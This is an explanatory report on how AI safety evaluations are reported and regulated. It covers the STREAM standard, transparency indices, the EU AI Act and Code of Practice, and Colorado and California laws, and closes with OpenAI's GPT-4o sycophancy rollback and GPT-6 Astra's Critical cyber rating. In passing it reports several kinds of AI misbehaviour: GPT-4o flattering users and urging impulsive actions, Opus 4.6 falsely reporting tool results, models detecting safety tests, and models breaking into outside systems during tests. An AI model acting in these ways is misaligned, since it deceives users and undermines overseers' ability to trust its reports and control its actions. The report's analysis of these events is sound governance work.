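| It refused ten of the 50 questions, and the testers marked those wrong. | It got 21 of the 40 it attempted, or 53%, so the 42% partly reflects unwillingness to answer. |
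| With its refusal training removed, web search and better prompts, it got 30 of 50, or 60%. | The interval, 46% to 72%, is now entirely above the experts' average. |
| Before testing, the developer had told a government institute that a score above 50% in any condition would require extra safeguards. | The developer has to add them or explain why it changed its mind. |

Someone who stopped at the second row would have reached roughly the right conclusion for a bad reason. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the questions as independent and ignore the uncertainty in the experts' average. If the last interval, 46% to 72%, were widened to account for this, it might include the experts' 40%, which would weaken the evidence that the model beats them.

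*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a real precedent for the change of format. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks a single answer. An earlier model, o1, had the same score, so o3 seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models the harder version, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation to use the harder one, but readers had no way to tell that the easier version might be hiding an improvement.

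### How published reports scored

Reed and his co-authors, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

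The developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 had been met by at least one developer, eight of them fully and the other eight only in part. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning.

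Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Google could have included most of this comparison without running any new tests.

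These models now have successors, and the reviewers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. STREAM was called version 1 and was meant to be revised, but no second version appears to have followed. Some preliminary advice was added on uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI help. Others have since worked on related standards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a broader reporting scheme, and SecureBio now follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside assessors.

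### Alignment tests and refund agents

STREAM suggests that the standard would be fairly easy to extend to tests of hacking or of AI research. Tests of alignment and of refund agents are further from its original subject, but its criteria on test construction, grading and statistics apply to them with little change. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, gives the example of a claim that a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on HarmBench. To check this claim, a reader would need the prompts, the scoring rules, the judge's instructions and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the prompts and the judge's instructions, and they don't explain why 94% should be good enough.

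Elicitation has to work differently in an alignment test, because pushing a model hard can produce the dishonesty that the testers are looking for. Testers should therefore record their full instructions and any pressure they applied, such as the order to maximise profits in the vending-machine test of Opus 4.6. They should also record how often the model recognised that it was in a test, which STREAM doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a testing lab in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for such awareness.

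The furniture retailer has a different problem, because it will sell customers a whole system. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI on what people can do. A test of the refund agent is a test of a configured system. The retailer should run it with exactly the safeguards its customers will get, and record the details that STREAM either leaves out or treats as background:

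- the exact model version and its reasoning setting
- the system prompt, and which company's filters were on
- the tools, with their permissions and the refund cap
- the languages and kinds of customer in the test messages, with separate results for each

A human baseline is difficult and expensive to obtain in a weapons test, but it is easy here because the retailer already has staff who handle refunds. An agent that wrongly pays 2% of unjustified claims might be an improvement if the staff wrongly pay 4%, but it would be hard to defend if they pay 0.1%. Grading is easier too, since the payment log shows whether money left the account. Someone still has to read the agent's replies to check whether it told the truth about the payment.

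Chae and colleagues propose a checklist for downloadable models that adds the date of the test and the name of any AI judge. It has boxes for whether the developer repeated its safety tests after training the model on another model's output or on people's preferences. It also has boxes for attacks that disguise a request by translating or encoding it. A retailer that trains downloaded weights further would have to repeat such tests itself. If it is choosing between two providers, it could also use the question in *Evaluation Cards* about which choices of data, prompts and scoring make the comparison fair.

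*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, begins with the purpose of the test and the use it is meant to inform. The retailer could state both in one sentence, which would stop a colleague from later citing a test of delivery questions as evidence that the model handles refund questions safely.

### How much developers publish

Many releases come with no results to grade. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match published safety results to only 31 specific models. Only nine of those had a result available by launch, when a firm that adopts a model on the first day would need it. SemiAnalysis found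 no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

The developers may have run tests privately. The count also gives every release equal weight, whether it is an obscure variant from 2021 or a flagship from 2026. An average over nine companies hides differences between them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found Z.ai, one of the nine, more transparent than its Chinese peers.

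The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows some comparison across countries. For its latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items about their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100. These are the percentages of available points for the topics closest to testing and downstream use:

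| Topic | Average of 13 | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | IBM | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks, including test results | 32 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards in the model | 37 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Safeguards and guidance for downstream use | 75 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Secrecy about risks was therefore common among American companies too.

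A company could earn most of the points behind the 75% in the bottom row by describing the safeguards it offers or recommends to its customers. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published measurements of the effect of the safeguards in their models. A deploying firm can therefore expect much more advice than evidence that the advice works. Every company kept a change log, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no policy on how they number and retire versions. Their customers may find it hard to tell whether an old test still applies to the model they are using.

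The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risk. That would give buyers some influence over what providers disclose, though Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39. The Index covers models current in May 2025, so it doesn't cover what these companies disclose about newer models.

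### Could the detail help attackers?

A full account of a biological weapons test might teach someone how to make a weapon, or how to get past the model's safeguards. STREAM therefore lets a developer withhold hazardous details from the public without losing points, provided the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. A sample question can still show how difficult the test was with the pathogen and the method blacked out.

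The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, would keep more from the public. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) puts the models tested, the main findings and the limitations of a study in a public tier. It reserves in-depth methods and fully specified threats for trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities for private disclosure. The outside statement matters because a furniture retailer is unlikely to belong to a trusted network for biosecurity and would have to rely on someone else's account of the methods.

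Complete test transcripts are a harder case because they can help outside evaluators find mistakes in a developer's methods but may also contain hazardous information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses this problem and suggests redacting whatever isn't central to the results and restricting who can read the riskiest reports.

The objection is strong for laboratory protocols and working attacks on safeguards, but weak for most of what the three reports in Reed's study left out. An attacker gains almost nothing from a confidence interval or from learning whether anyone checked the grader. For the refund agent, a public list of hidden instructions that had fooled it would help fraudsters, but the number of attempts and the success rate would be of little use to them. Developers may also keep their elicitation methods secret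 because they are commercially valuable, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the reason is security or commercial value.

### Could strict demands make developers publish less?

Something like this may have happened to the Transparency Index. The 2025 edition made several items harder to satisfy, and 55 of its 100 items were new. The average score fell by 17 points. More worryingly, only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared their own reports in 2024, left the researchers to gather the information.

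The lower scores are poor evidence of growing secrecy, because the scoring rules also became stricter. The lower participation is better evidence, but the researchers had also contacted more companies, including some new ones. Among those that declined, one said its team was too busy and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. IBM and Writer raised their scores under the stricter rules. But the change in scoring can't explain why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

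A developer that publishes a 200-page system card gives critics more to find fault with than a competitor that publishes nothing. If only the first developer gets bad press, developers will learn to publish less. Critics can reduce this effect by asking competitors that published nothing the same questions. For example, Anthropic admits that it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6, and critics can ask whether other developers did the same with their models.

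Another argument against poor cards is that people believe them. Gao and colleagues found that some downstream developers already take model makers' safety practices on trust, and a long document could increase that trust without justifying it. A reader who took the two scores of 59% at face value would have been more wrong about o3 than someone who had seen no scores. A poor card is still better than none if readers can see what is missing, because they can then use what is there and ask about the rest. STREAM rewards such incomplete efforts with half points, but it treats a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if the report fully meets every criterion that applies.

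A deploying firm comparing providers can treat every missing item as unknown, whether the provider left one line blank or published no card. The firm should then never rank a provider that reports a 5% failure rate below one that hasn't disclosed its rate, unless it has tested the second provider's model itself and found it better.

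## What the law makes a provider hand over: the European Union, Colorado and California

A furniture retailer that asks a large provider for a missing sample size has little leverage, because it is one of many thousands of customers. Laws can give it more. The EU's AI Act requires providers to give certain information to firms that build on their models. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required developers to tell business customers how they had evaluated certain systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

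### Two sets of documents

The AI Act calls models such as Claude and GPT "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for them through its AI Office. *Article 53* requires each provider to prepare two sets of documents. Paragraph 1(a) covers technical documentation that the provider must give to the AI Office and national authorities when they ask, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Paragraph 1(b) covers information for firms that intend to build the model into an AI system. It doesn't mention evaluation results, but the information has to give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

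If the retailer offers its refund agent in the EU, it should qualify for the second set, because writing the prompt and connecting the model to its order database make it a downstream provider. If it had bought a finished agent from a software company, that company would be entitled to the information, and the retailer would depend on what the company passed on.

The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the second set. The provider must describe the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the licence, and the release date and methods of distribution. It must also give the architecture and number of parameters, the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools and software needed to connect the model to other systems. The last item is information about the data used for "training, testing and validation", such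 as where the data came from and how the provider prepared it. This is the only mention of testing, and it concerns the data rather than the model's performance, so a provider could supply everything on the list without revealing any of the model's failures.

The list is only a minimum, though, and the general requirement of a good understanding still applies. Opus 4.6 sometimes reported that a tool had returned the expected result when the tool had returned something else. A firm that didn't know this could hardly claim to understand the model's limitations, so the retailer can argue that paragraph 1(b) covers this fault even though Annex XII doesn't mention it.

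### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta and Alibaba aren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

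The Code's transparency chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has tick-boxes showing who gets each item. Signatories should give downstream providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The authorities receive their items only when the AI Office asks, and only if they strictly need them.

| Subject | What the retailer receives | What only the authorities can obtain |
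|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider's name, model and version names, release dates, any earlier model it modifies | Evidence that a copy is authentic |
| Design | Brief description of the architecture, a range for the model's size, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Exact size, main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Distribution | Ways to get the model, type of licence, any extra assets on offer, such as code | Links to the licences, level of access through each channel |
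| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | Nothing further |
| Integration | Instructions and tools, required hardware and software | Nothing |
| Training process | Nothing | Main stages, what the provider designed the model to optimise, reasons for key choices |
| Data | Types, broad categories of source, general account of cleaning and filtering | How the provider obtained and selected the data, its amount, subjects, regions and languages, checks for bias and unsuitable material |
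| Computing and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy, computation needed to run the model |

The AI Office alone receives some of the most exact figures, such as the model's total size. National authorities get a range.

Some of this is useful to the retailer, especially the list of versions, since several large providers disclose no policy on how they number them. But the form has the provider tell only the authorities some things the retailer would want to know, such as which other models the provider used to generate training data. The retailer learns only whether the provider used any such data that isn't public.

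No column of the form has a field for safety test results. The closest is a field for extra assets that a provider chooses to share, such as "model evaluation code". Even the authorities' copy has no place for results, although Article 53(1)(a) lists them among the documents that every provider must keep. The Code covers evaluation records in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. The provider of a smaller model could therefore complete the form without recording any test results.

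### Where the test results go

The Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they assumed only about five to 15 providers would be covered. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

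The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report before they put such a model on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks. The provider must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it tried to draw out the model's best performance, and how the scores compare with those of people and of other versions of the model. STREAM requires much of the same information. The provider must also justify its decision to go ahead and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

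For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of what the testers entered and what the model produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples show what the test looked like but are unlikely to show a rare failure. If the model fails 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that none of the five contains a failure.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. It should normally have the report by the time the model goes on sale. If it accepts that a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. A provider generally has to send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why. The provider must also update the report if, for example, a serious incident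 undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

The public gets much less. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards, and the provider can remove commercially sensitive information. A provider doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 contained far more than the rule requires, so the rule would make more difference to a provider that publishes little.

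The retailer has no right to the full report, and would probably find little in it about refunds. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists risks including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An agent that pays 2% of unjustified claims isn't a systemic risk, even if it costs the retailer a lot of money.

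### A request for results in Finnish

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (AGORA, 2025) requires each signatory to publish contact details that downstream providers can use to request further information. The signatory must then supply what they need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their system and to comply with the Act. It must do so within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request, "save for exceptional circumstances". The signatory may still protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

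Suppose the retailer opens shops in Finland, and the provider's system card has no separate results for Finnish. The documentation form doesn't help, because the field for the languages in the provider's data goes only to the authorities. The retailer therefore writes to the contact address, names the exact version it uses, and asks:

- whether the provider tested that version in Finnish for harmful replies, hidden instructions and false reports about what a tool returned
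- how many prompts and responses each test had, and how many failures
- whether Finnish speakers wrote the prompts or software translated them
- which reasoning setting, system prompt and filters were on
- what weaknesses in Finnish the provider already knows about

It should also explain why it needs the answers. For instance, it needs to know whether the model is easier to fool in Finnish so that it can set a sensible limit on the refunds the agent can pay without an employee checking the claim.

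The provider may reply that it found no failures in 100 Finnish prompts. By the rule of three, the true failure rate on messages like those in the test could still be about 3%. But the retailer now has a number, and it can add tests with its own prompt and customers' messages.

The provider may be more likely to answer that it never tested in Finnish. The Code requires providers to supply information, but nothing in it clearly obliges them to run a new test for a customer. The answer is still useful because the retailer then knows it has to test in Finnish itself.

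If the provider refuses because its test prompts are a trade secret, the retailer can instead ask for the number of trials and failures. Those two numbers seem less likely to be a trade secret, though a provider might worry that competitors would use them in advertising.

The provider could also argue that the retailer doesn't need the results. A refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so the retailer's duties are light. The main one is to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, which doesn't require Finnish test results. (Article 25 has a separate duty to assist makers of high-risk systems.) The retailer would have to argue that it needs the results to understand the model's limitations. Even then, a strict reader might insist that the information serve both purposes, understanding the model and complying with the Act, because the Code joins them with "and".

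The 14-day limit is in the Code, not the Act, so a provider that hasn't signed the transparency chapter hasn't promised to meet it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both of the Act's documentation duties if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A retailer that downloads a small open model therefore has no right to ask its developer for anything under Article 53(1)(b), but it can run its Finnish tests on exactly the version it will use. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

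### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use these powers where discussions aren't enough.

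Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under Article 91, the Commission can request any document that a provider has to prepare under Article 53. The AI Office can therefore obtain the documents a provider gives its customers and check whether they are accurate.

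A downstream provider can start this process with a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened just before the powers took effect, accepts complaints in any official EU language. The retailer must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, preferably with documents. The retailer gets a reference number, but the Commission sets no date for a decision.

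This is a slow remedy for a firm that wants to launch a product next month. The channel covers only breaches of the Act, so the retailer can't complain just because the provider took three weeks to reply instead of two. It would have to argue that the provider hasn't given it the understanding that Article 53 requires. Complaints are confidential but not anonymous, and a small firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

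The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

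The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that these requests come before any formal investigation and that the Commission hasn't named the companies. Neither Euractiv nor The Star mentions a question about what providers give to the firms that build on their models. The AI Office had good reason to ask about other matters first, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. But the retailer can't yet tell how seriously the AI Office will take a complaint about missing documentation.

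### Colorado's duty to describe the evaluation

Colorado's first AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, dealt with test information more directly. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. Developers had to give deployers, the businesses that use a system, documentation of how the system, before they received it, "was evaluated for performance and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination". Developers also had to describe the system's known limitations, the data behind it, the steps they had taken against discrimination, and how the deployer should use and monitor it.

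That is closer to what a deploying firm needs than anything in Annex XII, but while the Act required the developer to describe how it had evaluated the system, it didn't expressly require the scores. The Act was mainly about discrimination, so a developer could have complied without testing for hidden instructions or false statements. It also wouldn't have covered the refund agent, because a refund isn't one of the decisions on its list. If the agent had also decided which customers could buy a sofa on credit, the law probably would have applied.

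Colorado never put the Act into effect. After xAI challenged it on constitutional grounds and the US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side, a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's case could delay it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the date in late November.

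The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions in much the same areas. Developers must still give deployers information, but apparently less of it. A Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), lists intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and instructions for proper use. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* also mentions training data and the system's constraints. Neither mentions a requirement to describe how the developer evaluated the system. A deployer might still learn about test results through the "known limitations", but only if the developer regards a bad result as a limitation.

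Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, so a deployer that receives poor documentation can't sue under it. Until 2030, developers and deployers have 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated.

### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish disclosures but not to send anything to their customers. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to check what they say. The disclosures are also supposed to help legislators decide what to require later.

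The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. When such a developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

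A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its published safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card. If it removes information to protect trade secrets or public safety, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Each violation can cost it up to $1 million.

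This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The summary of results therefore covers much the same subjects as the EU's Model Report and is no more likely to cover refunds. The list of supported languages would somewhat help the retailer in Finland, but a provider can support a language without running any safety tests in it.

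Publication has advantages over private delivery. The retailer can read the report before choosing a provider and doesn't have to prove that it qualifies. Researchers can compare it with earlier reports and point out mistakes, which they can't do with a letter to one customer. But a developer writing for everyone won't answer a question about one firm's product, and has to leave out whatever would help attackers. A private answer can be more specific, and the retailer could agree to keep it confidential.

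Two other states have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require them. An auditor can find out whether a developer followed its own framework, which readers of the developer's own summary usually can't.

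### Would a fixed minimum become a formality?

The main argument for a fixed minimum is that most buyers can't negotiate one. A bank may be able to insist on test results before it signs a contract, but a furniture retailer usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. A minimum also makes it easier to compare providers and notice omissions. Interviews by Gao and colleagues also suggest that many firms won't ask for test results.

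The objection is that providers will fill the fields with text that satisfies lawyers without informing anyone. There is some evidence for this. Chae and colleagues found general warnings in the safety fields of many model cards. The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and Euractiv reports that many AI labs had provided only sketchy information or none. That was before the Commission could impose fines, so it is weaker evidence of what providers will do now. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will affect whether providers treat the Code as serious rules or as a voluntary gesture.

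A minimum can also become the most that a provider will disclose. A provider that has completed every field of the EU form can tell the retailer that it has done what the Code requires, and the retailer then has to show why it needs more. Without an official form, a firm might have got a better answer, but only if it was important enough to the provider.

Businesses object to the cost as well. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado hasn't estimated the cost of its new rules, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber lobbies for business, but asking for an estimate and time to prepare is reasonable. The cost objection is weaker against a form like the EU's, which a company that already writes 200-page system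 cards can manage. The recommended lengths of the form's written answers add up to about 3,000 words, of which about 1,100 go to downstream providers.

A field is less likely to become a formality if it requires specific facts. A provider can answer "Describe how you evaluated the system" with boilerplate about rigorous testing. That is much harder if the field requires the version tested, the date, the languages, the safeguards that were on, and the number of trials and failures. A provider could still choose easy tests or report only the ones that went well. But a customer can check some of the reported facts by repeating the test, and it is easier to prove that a number is false than that a description is misleading.

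The EU could add such fields without a new Act, because Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XII as technology develops. A table of safety results, with the number of trials beside each failure rate, would probably add one page to a provider's documentation. It wouldn't cover every customer's language or product, so the retailer would still need the right to ask about Finnish.

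## When a bad result stops a release: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

The EU and California require the largest providers to report how they assessed a model's risks, but largely let the providers decide which results should stop a release. Some providers set *release thresholds* in advance, which are test results that block a release or attach conditions to it. Two OpenAI releases show how these decisions work in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users, a behavior that no threshold covered. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's own rules.

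### What OpenAI tested before the GPT-4o update

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*.

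OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before the launch:

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, and answers about suicide or health | No problem reported |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt "slightly off" |
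| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how strong the favorable results were or how many people took part in the trial. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, though it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

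The expert testers didn't specifically report sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' vague doubts against favourable test results. It launched the model because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then measured whether users approved. A flattering model would likely do well in both the training and the trial.

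### How OpenAI withdrew it

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something harmful, that would have been 5,000 people.

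OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even if a user trial went well. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early-testing phase for some launches, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

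These were sensible changes, but OpenAI didn't say how much flattery would be too much. An outsider can see that a launch went ahead, but not whether a tester objected or how OpenAI weighed the objection.

### What API customers were told

Both accounts describe GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and neither mentions customers who use the model through the API. If the furniture retailer had run its refund agent on GPT-4o, it would have had to work out for itself whether the agent had changed. Others read the accounts as covering only ChatGPT. The blogger Willison (2025), who found the first account thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage, referred to "the custom GPT-4o model used by ChatGPT". On OpenAI's developer forum, someone titled a thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. A user there asked for a simple change log and a way to defer or decline updates.

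The retailer had good reason to ask whether its model was affected, because a sycophantic refund agent might agree with every customer who felt entitled to a refund. OpenAI could have answered by listing the affected versions. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it had included too little about the changes in its release notes.

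### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for AI capabilities that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that flatters its users falls well outside that scope. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing risks and the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of threat.

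A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra had. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws, but it might have learned about some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and it produced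 working attacks on both without their guidance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a less clear result from an outside test by Irregular, a security lab. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the definition of Critical concerns attacks on well-protected systems, a company eager to avoid that rating could have used this result to argue for High. OpenAI chose Critical, the more cautious rating. It also rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for AI research.

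### What a Critical rating required

A High rating requires safeguards before a model goes on sale. A Critical rating also requires them during development, and under the framework OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security rules and continued other work on the model. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The rating wasn't the only cause of delay. OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

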